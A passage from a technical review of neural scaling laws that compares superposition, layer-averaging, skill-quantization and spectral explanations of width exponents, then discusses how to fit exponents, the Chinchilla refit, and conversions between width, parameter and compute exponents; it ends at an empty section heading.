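A related toy model seems to give a steeper exponent. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed 1,024 features into K dimensions with a fixed random matrix and trained a K × K matrix between the compression and the reconstruction. Their main result is about training time, but they also found the best K for a given amount of computation, measured as the number of training steps times K². They report that the best K roughly doubles when computation increases tenfold. If the loss is the sum of a term falling as 1/t in training time t and a term falling as K^−β, the best K grows as the 1/(2 + β) power of computation. The doubling then implies β of about 1.3, and their preliminary fitted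 power of 0.27 implies about 1.7. These estimates are indirect and not very precise, but both are above 1. One likely reason is that their largest networks had K equal to the number of features, where the trained matrix can undo the compression completely. The loss would then fall faster than 1/K as K approaches that number.

### From the toy model to language models

To apply the theory to the four published model families, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its vector from the language-model head. Every token had a vector of nonzero length, even though the vocabularies are much larger than the widths, and the group counts this as strong superposition. The average squared overlap between the vectors, scaled to length 1, fell roughly as 1/m, but the measurements were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to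 1, well inside the range where the toy model gives a width exponent of 1.

The overlap measurements are limited evidence because random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. A language model could therefore show the same overlap even if training had done nothing to reduce interference. The measurements do rule out some alternatives, such as a head whose vectors all crowd into a few directions at every width, but they don't show that the overlaps cause the loss. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, where they say the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but don't identify what makes loss fall throughout the network.

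The toy model also uses squared error, whereas language models use the logarithmic loss. Liu and colleagues relate the two approximately by assuming that the final vector points exactly along the vector of the correct token, as it would if the layers made no errors. Each wrong token then gets a score proportional to its overlap with the correct one. When the overlaps are small, the loss can be expanded in powers of them. The group attributes the first-order terms to correlations in the text, because words that can follow the same phrase tend to have similar vectors, and treats these terms as independent of width. The second-order terms are squared overlaps and fall as 1/m. The argument also requires the lengths of the token vectors to stay about the same as models widen, which the group checked and found roughly true.

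Treating tokens as features is convenient but leaves out grammar, topics, facts and much else that a language model must represent. Guo and colleagues note that researchers have extracted millions of feature directions from the hidden layers of language models. At a width of 318, m²/2 exceeds a vocabulary of 50,257, but exceeding ten million features would take a width of nearly 4,500. Most models narrower than that would have a large group of rare, heavily overlapping features. Nobody knows how the frequencies of such features are distributed, so we can't say whether their exponent is below 1.5.

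Another problem is that positive weight decay suppresses superposition in the toy model, yet language models are usually trained with it and are still strongly superposed by Liu and colleagues' measure. The group suggests, but hasn't tested, that the logarithmic loss may be responsible, since even a rare token needs a vector that keeps its score low in contexts where it doesn't belong.

The toy models also match language models less closely on training time than on width. Chen and colleagues found that with superposition the loss fell roughly as 1/t in the middle of training, where t is training time, whatever the feature frequencies. In language models the corresponding exponent is nearer one third, which Liu and Gore attribute to the softmax function that converts scores into probabilities. They cite the toy result as a preliminary sign that other sets of exponents exist. That reading is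 reasonable, but it implies that leaving softmax out of the toy model changes the training-time exponent by about a factor of three. The claim that the width exponent stays the same without softmax rests on the small-overlap approximation.

### Averaging across layers

Superposition accounts only for the loss from limited width. For depth, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues propose that most layers do similar work and that their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of ℓ layers moves the vector 1/ℓ of the way to its destination, with an independent random error also proportional to 1/ℓ. The total variance is then proportional to ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ. Close to the best possible output, the loss increases with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

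The group compared this with two other ways a network could use its layers. Layers might build increasingly abstract features, as textbooks often describe. Or they might follow a smooth path in small steps, like a numerical solution of a differential equation, with an error proportional to 1/ℓ² at each step. If these errors are independent, their sum is proportional to ℓ^−1.5, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³.

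To test which description fits, the group measured how much each layer of Pythia-410M rotates a token's vector. The first and last layers rotated it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers between rotated it by small, similar angles, and nearly all the exceptions were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models these angles were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, which counts against the idea that extra layers add new levels of abstraction. The directions of successive changes were only weakly related, which would be unexpected if the vector followed a smooth path.

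The group then trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network of 128 layers. When the larger network's layers had independent random weights, the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ and the pattern of small turns resembled that in Pythia. When its layers all had the same weights, which gave the small networks a smooth path to learn, the exponent began near 1 and rose to 3 during training. But when the correct output was sharply peaked on a few options, training was so slow that the exponent stayed near 1. Next-token predictions are often sharply peaked, so a smooth process could also produce an inverse-depth law in language models if training is unfinished. The weak relation between successive changes is therefore better evidence against a smooth process than the exponent is. The group accepts that it can't exclude other mechanisms, and that layers may form sets with different functions,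 with averaging inside each set.

Averaging across layers could also affect the width exponent, because the published models get deeper as they get wider. If depth were exactly proportional to width, this averaging would make the loss fall as 1/m even without superposition. The 0.91 fit to published models therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the superposition account depends on results that separate width from depth, such as the 0.98 fit to the Chinchilla runs.

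### Other explanations of the exponent

Averaging can also produce a 1/m law from width itself. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), keep the training data fixed and let the width grow without limit. A very wide network then behaves like an infinitely wide one plus a random disturbance from its many separate parts. By the central limit theorem, the variance of the disturbance is proportional to 1/m, and so is the extra loss. In a similar model by Song and colleagues (2024), many units perform the same task with independent noise, which averages out. Liu and colleagues object that both results apply mainly to networks with ample capacity for their data, while language models have far more to represent than they have room for. Even so, these theories show that an exponent of 1 is not distinctive, because many kinds of averaging over independent errors could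 produce a 1/m curve.

The same paper by Bahri and colleagues also covers the opposite case, in which data are unlimited and model size limits performance. Here the exponent depends on the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2022) suppose that a network learns a function on a surface, or manifold, of dimension d, and that a larger network can divide the surface into more pieces. In a rough version of the argument, N parameters give about N pieces, each with a diameter proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight line or plane within each piece, the error is proportional to the square of the diameter, and the squared error is proportional to N^(−4/d). In the Chinchilla family, N grows as the 2.52 power of width, so the width exponent is about 10/d. It would equal 1 if d were about 10, but the theory gives no reason to expect that value for language.

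*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) assumes instead that ability consists of many separate skills, which a model learns starting with those most often useful. Skills the model has no room for add to the loss, just as dropped features do in weak superposition, and the sum has the same form. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its width, a width exponent of 1 requires α = 2. If the number is proportional to the parameter count, α must be about 1.4 for models shaped like the Chinchilla family.

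Spectral theories give similar formulas. They break the function to be learned into components of decreasing size and treat the network as a linear model that can capture only a limited number of them. If the sizes follow a power law with exponent α, the width exponent is again α − 1. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) gave a solvable model of this kind. Bordelon and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 to networks that learn their own features, and in other work treated width and depth separately. According to Liu and Gore, the exponents in these theories depend on both the data and the architecture, for example the number of linear layers.

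Each of these data-based theories has a free parameter that nobody has measured properly for language: the dimension of the manifold, the frequencies of skills or the sizes of the components. Supporters can choose a value that gives an exponent of 1, so the observed exponent hardly tests these theories. Superposition makes a firmer prediction, since 1/m follows from the geometry for a wide range of frequencies. This is an advantage, but a limited one, because several other mechanisms make the same prediction.

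Liu and Gore also suggest that both kinds of theory may be right in different conditions. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the statistics of the data may determine the exponents. Later the predictions become more peaked, and the exponents may settle at values that don't depend on the data. They developed this idea for training time, where the exponent predicted from language statistics, 0.14 to 0.19, matches early training but not later training. Whether anything similar happens with width is an open question.

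### An experiment to separate them

The most useful experiment would change the frequencies in the training text and see whether the width exponent changes. Liu and colleagues did this in their toy model, but no one seems to have done it with a transformer. Synthetic text would be best, because the experimenter would know the true probabilities and could calculate the floor exactly. The models would need the same depth, a wide range of widths, and enough fresh text for each to stop improving. The theories then predict the following width exponents, if the frequencies that the experimenter controls are those of the features or skills that matter:

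| Theory | α = 1.2 | α = 1.4 | α = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong superposition | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Skills in order of frequency, number proportional to width | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Skills in order of frequency, number proportional to parameters | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Averaging of independent errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row assumes that parameters grow as the square of width when depth is fixed. Its prediction matches that of superposition at α = 1.8, so very unequal frequencies would not distinguish the two. The experiment should therefore concentrate on values of α below 1.5. A spectral theory gives the same values as the second row if the component sizes follow the feature frequencies. A manifold theory predicts no change with α as long as the dimension of the data stays the same, and varying that dimension could test it.

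Averaging and superposition both predict an exponent of 1 in the first two columns. Changing the amount of data would help distinguish the two explanations. Averaging gives 1/m when the data are limited and the network is large enough to fit them. As more fresh text is added at the same widths, the exponent from averaging should give way to one that depends on the data. The interference from superposition should remain, with about the same exponent and coefficient.

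A more direct test would change the overlaps. One could increase the weight decay on the token vectors until the rare ones shrink to almost nothing, while keeping the text, depth and widths the same. If superposition explains the exponent, the loss should rise and the width exponent should fall from about 1 towards α − 1. Liu and colleagues mention nGPT, a transformer design that fixes the lengths of its vectors and trains faster than usual, as possible evidence that encouraging superposition helps. But nGPT constrains much more than the token vectors, and faster training at one size does not measure the width exponent.

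### Where the power law should begin and end

A 1/m law can't hold at every width, and superposition theory now gives a lower limit on the widths where it applies. Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with vectors of nearly equal length and the other with vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were equally frequent and important. As width increased, more features joined the first group, until at a critical width it included all of them. The loss fell slowly with width up to this point, then roughly as 1/m. Guo and colleagues describe the change as a phase transition because the fraction of represented features rises continuously to 1 and the loss curve bends at the width where it reaches 1.

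The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on the width. Keeping it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as 1/m. The costs are about equal when

m* ~ E ln(n/E)

where the formula leaves out a constant of order 1. For 10,000 features with 50 active, E ln(n/E) is about 265. When some features are more common than others, the network represents the rare ones last, and the critical width is higher.

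Nobody knows n or E for a language model. If there were a million features with 100 active at a time, the formula would give a width of about 900. Some of the models in the published families are narrower than that, and a fit that combined models from both sides of the transition would not measure the exponent on either side. Guo and colleagues cite one result that may show the effect in practice. Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow models to imitate a language model and found that the narrow models' loss levelled off when the width fell below a value of this form.

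The two toy studies disagree about how the loss depends on E, the number of active features. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to E, while Guo and colleagues found that above the transition it grew nearly as the square of E. They may differ only because they cover different ranges, since Liu's experiments had between 1 and 7.5 active features on average and Guo's formula assumes many. The disagreement matters for estimating the number of features in a language model from its loss, which Guo and colleagues suggest might be possible.

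Interference should disappear once the width m reaches the number of features ν, because every feature can then have a vector perpendicular to all the others. If the features are tokens, ν is the vocabulary size. For large ν, the Welch limit on the average squared overlap is almost exactly 1/m − 1/ν. The 1/ν term doesn't depend on width, so a fit with an adjustable floor would absorb it. The width term would therefore keep its 1/m shape until m = ν and then stop improving, with no gradual bend beforehand that a forecaster could use to predict the end.

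A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is about 5.5 times the width of OPT-66B, the widest model in the four-family fit. According to Chen and colleagues, vocabularies now range from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. But the predicted end point depends on treating tokens as the features. A model as wide as its vocabulary could separate all its output tokens while millions of more abstract features still interfered with each other in its hidden layers. The limit would then be at a much greater width, and no one can calculate it without knowing how many features there are.

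The other theories make different predictions about where the power law ends. If models learn skills in order of frequency, the loss follows a power law only as far as the skill frequencies do, and the curve bends downwards as the model begins to run out of skills to learn. In manifold and spectral theories, the power law ends when the amount of data becomes the limiting factor. If wider models reduce loss by averaging independent errors, the power law has no end point in width, and the loss approaches a level that only more data can reduce.

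Developers may stop widening their models well before any of these limits. Liu and colleagues observe that between about 70 and 700 billion parameters, model families have grown mainly by adding layers. They argue that scaling by width is nearing its limit because it has become inefficient, and they expect the loss that depends on depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters.

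## Estimating an exponent

Some of the theories above predict a width exponent of 0.8 and others predict 1, so testing them requires a fairly accurate estimate. The exponent has to be fitted together with the floor and the coefficient, often from the losses of only a few models.

### The procedure

The models used to estimate a width exponent should have the same depth, data, tokenizer and training length, and each should have a learning rate that suits its width. It helps to space the widths by a constant factor, such as two, over as wide a range as the budget allows.

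The researcher then needs a formula. For a width sweep, the usual one is

L = K + C/m^α

where K is the loss that would remain at infinite width, including any that comes from limited depth or training data.

The fit should estimate K, C and α together. For any fixed α, the formula is a straight line in m^−α, so linear regression gives the best K and C. One can try many values of α, run a regression for each, and keep the α with the smallest sum of squared errors. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend this method, called variable projection, for the Chinchilla formula, where it reduces the search from five constants to the two exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used a general-purpose optimiser, which adjusts all five constants in small steps until the fit stops improving. They also measured errors in ln L and used the Huber loss, which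 counts small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few bad runs have less influence.

The next step is to estimate the uncertainty, although *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most existing methods give only a single best estimate. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which shows how much the result depends on which runs were included but can't show that the formula is wrong. To test the formula, the researcher has to predict the losses of models larger than any in the fit and compare the predictions with the measured losses. A close fit within the original range is weaker evidence, because quite different constants can give nearly the same curve there.

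### An example with a known answer

Suppose the true law is L = 1.8 + 800/m, and someone measures the loss without noise at five widths, each double the last. The table shows the slope between consecutive widths after subtracting different floors from the loss. The slope is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two remaining losses, and it is 1 everywhere with the correct floor of 1.8.

| Width | Loss | Slope, no floor | Slope, floor 1.70 | Slope, floor 1.80 | Slope, floor 1.85 |
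|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.363 | | | | |
| 1,024 | 2.581 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 2,048 | 2.191 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 4,096 | 1.995 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 8,192 | 1.898 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

With no floor subtracted, the slope falls from 0.38 to 0.07 as width increases. A straight line fitted to the five points on log-log axes would have a slope of 0.20, which corresponds to nothing in the true law. Even a floor 0.1 nat too low makes the slope fall from 0.92 to 0.58, because the extra 0.1 nat is 6% of the apparent reducible loss at a width of 512 but half of it at 8,192. If the floor is too high, the slope rises with width.

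Subtracting neighbouring losses removes the floor. Here the successive differences are 0.781, 0.391, 0.195 and 0.098 nats, and each is half the one before, so the exponent is log₂ 2 = 1. This calculation needs only three losses, at widths that keep doubling, but it is sensitive to noise. If the middle loss is off by up to 0.01 nats, the three narrowest models give an exponent between 0.94 and 1.06, while the three widest give one between 0.78 and 1.23. The widest models cost the most to train, and their losses have to be more accurate because the differences between them are so small. But a fit still needs them, since the narrow models are too far from the floor to show where it is.

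### A real width sweep

The 16-layer sweep in *The Depth Delusion*, by Fahim and Karim, shows how this works with real losses. The exponent already given for its three narrowest models comes from the first two improvements, 0.494 and 0.307 nats:

α = log₂(0.494/0.307) ≈ 0.69

If each doubling of width lowers the loss by 62% as much as the one before, all the doublings after 1,024 would together lower it by 0.307 × (0.62 + 0.62² + …), or about 0.50 nats. The loss would then fall from 3.128 toward a limit K of about 2.62.

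The fourth model, with a width of 1,536, can test the formula, which predicts a loss of about 3.01. The measured loss was 3.049. The error is only 1.4% of the total loss, but the loss fell by 0.08 nats from the third model to the fourth, not the predicted 0.12. Fitting the last three models instead gives an exponent of about 1.4 and a K of 2.95. Further widening could therefore remove about 0.4 nats of the loss at 1,536 according to the first fit, but only about 0.1 according to the second.

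Fitting all four models doesn't settle the matter, because the exponent and K can compensate for each other. The table gives the best fit for each of several fixed exponents, with the typical (root-mean-square) error and the predicted loss of a much wider model:

| Exponent | K | Typical error | Predicted loss at width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 0.028 | 2.66 |
| 0.8 | 2.76 | 0.010 | 2.83 |
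| 1.0 | 2.88 | 0.016 | 2.91 |
| 1.2 | 2.95 | 0.029 | 2.97 |

All four curves pass within about 0.05 nats of every measured loss, but they differ by 0.3 nats at a width of 8,192. The estimates of K and the exponent α are correlated. A higher K goes with a higher α, and the data determine the combination much better than either number alone. Separate error bars for K and α do not show this correlation.

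Whether a typical error of 0.016 nats is enough to reject an exponent of 1 depends on how much the losses would vary between repeated runs. Fahim and Karim used one random seed throughout, so they could not measure this variation. They argue that using one seed isolates the effect of architecture. It does keep the order of the training data the same, but models of different widths still start from different random weights, some of which may happen to lead to lower losses. The standard errors they give for their larger models, 0.006 to 0.011 nats, also leave out variation between seeds, because they are based on how much the loss fluctuated during the last tenth of each run.

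Every model in the study also had the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, although wider models usually do best with a lower one. All four models in the sweep trained on 6.4 billion tokens, which is 166 tokens per parameter for the narrowest and about 11 for the widest. Either choice could have raised the widest model's loss. The curve would then seem to level off early, and the fit would give a higher K and a larger exponent, as happens with the last three models.

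Fahim and Karim fitted a formula to all 30 of their models, which went up to about 7 billion parameters. The formula has terms for parameter count and training tokens and a penalty for too much depth, but no separate term for a loss floor. The parameter exponent came out at 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.65. A negative exponent would mean that larger models do worse, so the fit doesn't establish the direction of the effect. Fahim and Karim did not estimate a width exponent, but in the 16-layer models, parameter count grew as about the 1.54 power of width with embeddings included, so the interval is equivalent to a width exponent between −0.3 and 1.0.

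The same formula accounts for 92% of the variation in loss, but losses in the study run from 2.3 to 4.3 nats, and almost any formula in which loss falls with size and data would account for most of that. The typical error of 0.113 nats is larger than the difference between the two widest models in the sweep, and about as large as the 0.12-nat gap between a 32-layer and a 64-layer model that the study presents as its central finding. The larger models also trained on more data, up to 140 billion tokens, which may be one reason the fit could not separate the effects of size and data. When Fahim and Karim calculate how fast width and depth should grow with compute, they use the older exponents of Kaplan and colleagues instead of their own estimate.

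### Re-estimating the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit was wrong even though they had more than 400 runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered 245 from a scatter plot in the original paper. Each point's position gave the parameter count and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses from the main fit and ran the optimiser from a grid of 4,500 starting points.

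The new fit gave a parameter exponent of 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02, close to the original 0.339. The estimated loss floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.366, and both changes were far too large to be due to chance. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, which agreed with their two other methods and with the new fit's estimate of about 20.

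The compute-optimal parameter count grows as the a-th power of compute, where a = β/(α + β), α is the parameter exponent, and β is the data exponent. In the original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an unusually narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a at 0.513 and found that an 80% interval should be about 0.05 wide, about 50 times the original width. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 runs.

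A lead author on the Chinchilla study later explained what had happened. The program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them. This made the quantity it was minimising so small that the optimiser met its stopping rule before reaching the best fit. The optimiser also stopped early on every bootstrap resample, so the constants barely moved from where they started and the resampled fits agreed almost perfectly. The early stopping suspected above in the depth bootstrap of Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues would have worked the same way.

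Rounding caused a separate problem. The published data exponent was 0.28, while a comment in the paper's source file gave 0.2849. The exponent is applied to token counts in the billions, so even its third decimal place matters. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13% too large. The data terms calculated above for Gopher and Chinchilla use the rounded exponent and are about 14% too large.

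The five excluded runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. Putting them back raises the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45 and B, the coefficient of the data term, from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650. The parameter exponent hardly changes. The last two columns below give the loss that each fit predicts for a model with 1 billion parameters:

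| Fit | Floor | Data exponent | B | Loss at 10 billion tokens | Loss at 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.285 | 411 | 2.63 | 2.21 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.366 | 2,085 | 2.63 | 2.26 |
| Refit, 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.452 | 12,530 | 2.63 | 2.30 |

At 10 billion tokens, well inside the range of the data, the fits give the same loss to two decimal places even though B differs by a factor of 30. At 1 trillion tokens, twice the length of the longest run, their losses differ by 0.09 nats. The fitted parameters are correlated in the same way as in the width sweep, and more runs of similar size would not remove the correlation.

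### Later checks

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a more precise method of reading the plot. It estimated a at about 0.50, and the width of its interval, about 0.045, confirms the correction. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each bootstrap fit from the constants of the main fit. This should have little effect if the optimiser runs until it converges, so the result is compatible with early stopping as the cause of the narrow interval.

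Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, looked at the parameter counts instead of the losses. The counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by as much as 15% from those given by a standard formula, but the choice between them made no meaningful difference to the fitted constants or to the advice of about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed only the coefficient, as expected for a power law. Adding the same number to every count also changed the parameter exponent, which rose from 0.199 to 0.481 as the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, and the floor, which rose from 1.57 to 1.90. Adding 40 million nearly doubles the count of the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, but barely changes that of a model with 15 billion.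 The same fall in loss then takes place over a smaller ratio of sizes, so the curve looks steeper.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the main Chinchilla results are robust, which seems fair for the balance between parameters and data. But the parameter exponent is robust only if everyone counts parameters the same way. Width at least avoids this problem, because everyone agrees on how long a model's vectors are.

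Czech and colleagues tested the fitting methods. In one popular method, from the Chinchilla paper, researchers train models of several sizes on the same compute budget, fit a parabola to their losses, and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is only approximately a parabola. With noise-free losses generated from the published Chinchilla formula, the method underestimated the best number of training tokens by up to 5% when extrapolated to a larger budget. With losses from the published Llama 3 experiments, its estimate was about 60% higher than that of a direct fit. At the scale of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the difference would waste 6.5% of the compute. Czech and colleagues acknowledge that these figures assume the Chinchilla formula is correct.

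They prefer to fit the whole formula directly, but this also takes care. In another noise-free example, they measured how sharply the error rises as the constants move away from their true values. The curvature was 3.5 × 10¹¹ times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest, and the flattest directions were almost entirely made up of the coefficients A and B. Part of this difference comes from units, since A and B are in the hundreds and the exponents are below 1. Even so, an optimiser can easily get the exponents roughly right and stop before it has determined the coefficients. Solving for the coefficients by regression, as in variable projection, removes the flat directions.

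The estimated exponent also depends on the error measure. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the recovered Chinchilla runs in several ways. A fit using squared errors in the loss gave a parameter exponent of 0.351 and a data exponent of 0.459, while one using the Huber loss gave 0.324 and 0.408, with a floor 0.08 nats lower. Although the data were the same, the parameter exponents differ by more than the standard error of 0.02 that Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. Yet *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that over half did not fully specify their fitting methods.

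### Choosing the range

A researcher also has to decide which runs to include in the fit. There are good reasons to leave some out, since very small models may follow a different curve and badly under-trained ones may not fit the formula at all. But the exponent can depend heavily on which runs are excluded, as it did in Gemstones, and someone who tries several rules may be tempted to keep the one that gives the expected answer. As with the exclusions from the Chinchilla runs, it is safer to set a rule in advance and then report how the exponent changes as the rule becomes stricter. If the exponent keeps changing as the smallest models are removed, either the floor is wrong or the data do not follow one power law.

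Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves whose slope changes. With one change of slope, or break, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

where y is the loss or another measure of error and x is the size of the model or dataset. When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1, and y − a falls as a power law with exponent c₀. When x is much larger than d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f determines how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket and adds three constants.

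A formula this flexible can fit almost any smooth curve, so its value depends on how well it predicts points outside the fit. On a benchmark of 20 language tasks, it gave the best extrapolation in 75% of cases. Most of these tasks involved test accuracy or the loss of translation models, but five involved the ordinary loss of language models as training data increased. For those five, over the range tested, adding a floor to a power law improved predictions far more than allowing a break. A power law without a floor missed the held-out losses by 0.6% to 1.7%, and adding a floor reduced the error to between 0.03% and 0.17%. Allowing a break reduced the error further in four of the five cases, by at most 41%.

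Breaks can occur with width too. Caballero and colleagues fitted results from translation transformers whose test loss rose and then fell again as width increased, a pattern known as double descent that a simple power law can't fit. The critical width in superposition theory would be another break. A break of that kind might produce the steepening from 0.69 to about 1.4 in the 16-layer sweep, but so might a poorly trained model at the widest point. Four losses are too few to tell which explanation is right, because the formula with one break has six constants.

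Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest few points and keeping the version of the formula that predicts them best. This helps only with breaks that the data have already reached. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add four-digit numbers, and their error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, it needed data up to 415 examples. A fit therefore cannot reveal a sharp break that lies well beyond its largest model. A held-out test on models four times wider supports extrapolation by roughly that factor, but gives less assurance about models a hundred times wider.

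### What a reported exponent must state

An exponent is usable only if the reader knows which variable it applies to, over what range, and what else changed over that range. If the variable is parameter count, the reader also needs to know whether it includes embeddings. The loss floor must be reported with the exponent, because the same losses can be fitted with quite different exponents if the floors differ, and the uncertainty should cover both together. The simplest way to show this joint uncertainty is to publish the losses or the full set of bootstrap fits. A report of an exponent should also give the formula, the error measure, the optimiser and its starting points, the number of seeds, the rule for excluding runs, and the error on larger held-out models.

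For the 16-layer sweep, the estimated width exponent is about 0.8 (with K at 2.76), but values from 0.5 (K at 2.39) to 1.2 (K at 2.95) fit the losses to within about 0.03 nats on average. The estimate comes from four models between 256 and 1,536 wide, all trained on 6.4 billion tokens with one seed and one peak learning rate. A fit to the three narrowest models overestimated the loss improvement from the third to the fourth by about half.

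## Comparing exponents across setups

The 16-layer sweep gave a width exponent of about 0.8, and the refitted Chinchilla runs gave a parameter exponent of about 0.35. Doubling a model's width typically multiplies its parameter count by three to eight, so the larger exponent doesn't mean that loss fell twice as fast in the sweep.

### From width to parameters

Suppose the parameter count N grows as the k-th power of the width m across a family of models. Then m is proportional to N^(1/k), and

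C/m^α_m ∝ 1/N^(α_m/k)

so the parameter exponent is α_N = α_m/k. The table applies this to a width exponent of 1. In every row, doubling the width halves the term.

| How the family grows | k | Parameter exponent | Share of the term left after doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width only, at fixed depth | 2 | 0.50 | 71% |
| As in the Chinchilla models | 2.52 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Depth in proportion to width | 3 | 0.33 | 79% |

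A width exponent of 1 and a parameter exponent of 1/3 can therefore describe the same models. Liu and colleagues converted Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.35 to a width exponent of 0.88 by multiplying it by 2.52.

The value of k also depends on whether N includes embeddings, which grow only in proportion to width. With Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the embedding matrix makes up about 28% of the 73-million-parameter model and under 2% of the 6.8-billion-parameter one. Including it increases N by a larger proportion in small models, so N grows more slowly with width and k is lower.

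A larger parameter exponent doesn't always mean a better way to enlarge a model. In the formula that Liu and Gore fitted to Chinchilla, limited width adds twice as much loss as limited depth in a model of the best shape. If these losses are 2 units and 1 unit, quadrupling N through width alone doubles the width and reduces the total from 3 units to 2. Quadrupling N by growing width and depth together increases each by a factor of 1.59 and reduces the total to 1.9. The width-only family has the larger exponent, 1/2 against 1/3, but that exponent applies only to the width term. The depth term stays constant, so a fit would count it as part of the floor.

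### From parameters to compute

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations, where D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues count two operations per weight for each token in the forward pass, which makes the prediction, and four in the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights.

The exponent for compute then depends on how D changes. With D fixed, compute is proportional to N, and the size term has the same exponent for both. If D grows in proportion to N, compute grows as N², and the exponent is halved. If the developer always chooses the best split between parameters and tokens, the size and data terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where C is now compute and

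1/γ = 1/α_N + 1/β = k/α_m + 1/β

with β the data exponent. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, apply the equivalent formula γ = α_Nβ/(α_N + β) to both sets of Chinchilla constants. The original ones give 0.155 and the refitted ones 0.178. With the values that Liu and Gore propose, a width exponent of 1, depth in proportion to width and a data exponent of 1/3, γ is 1/6, or 0.167. So 1, 1/3 and 1/6 can all be correct exponents for one family of models.

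### Kaplan's 0.076 and Chinchilla's 0.34

Both of these exponents are for parameter count, but Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted what remained above a floor. If the loss has a floor, the slope of a log-log plot of total loss against N is

α_N × (size term)/(total loss)

and it shrinks as the size term becomes a smaller share of the total. The table shows this slope for the refitted Chinchilla formula with unlimited data. For the last column, N leaves out embeddings, as Kaplan's counts did. The conversion comes from Pearce and Song, who found that the total count in the Chinchilla models is about N + 47,491 × N^(1/3). The cube root appears because N grows roughly as the cube of the width, while the embeddings grow only as the width.

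| Parameters | Apparent exponent, all parameters counted | Apparent exponent, embeddings left out |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 billion | 0.03 | 0.03 |

When all parameters are counted, the exponent falls at every step, and the curve would visibly bend. Without embeddings, the exponent stays between 0.08 and 0.10 from 100,000 to 100 million parameters, close to 0.076. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out because the trends looked cleaner that way. Their line may be straight partly because two bends cancel, with the floor flattening the curve for large models and the missing embeddings flattening it for small ones. The calculation is only suggestive for the smallest sizes, since Pearce and Song fitted their conversion to models with at least 44 million parameters.

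Pearce and Song found much the same for compute. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate losses for 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, then fitted a power law without a floor to those losses. The compute exponent was 0.066 to 0.069, near the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported. With a floor, the exponent that describes the same losses is 0.155 to 0.178.

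### The disagreement over model size

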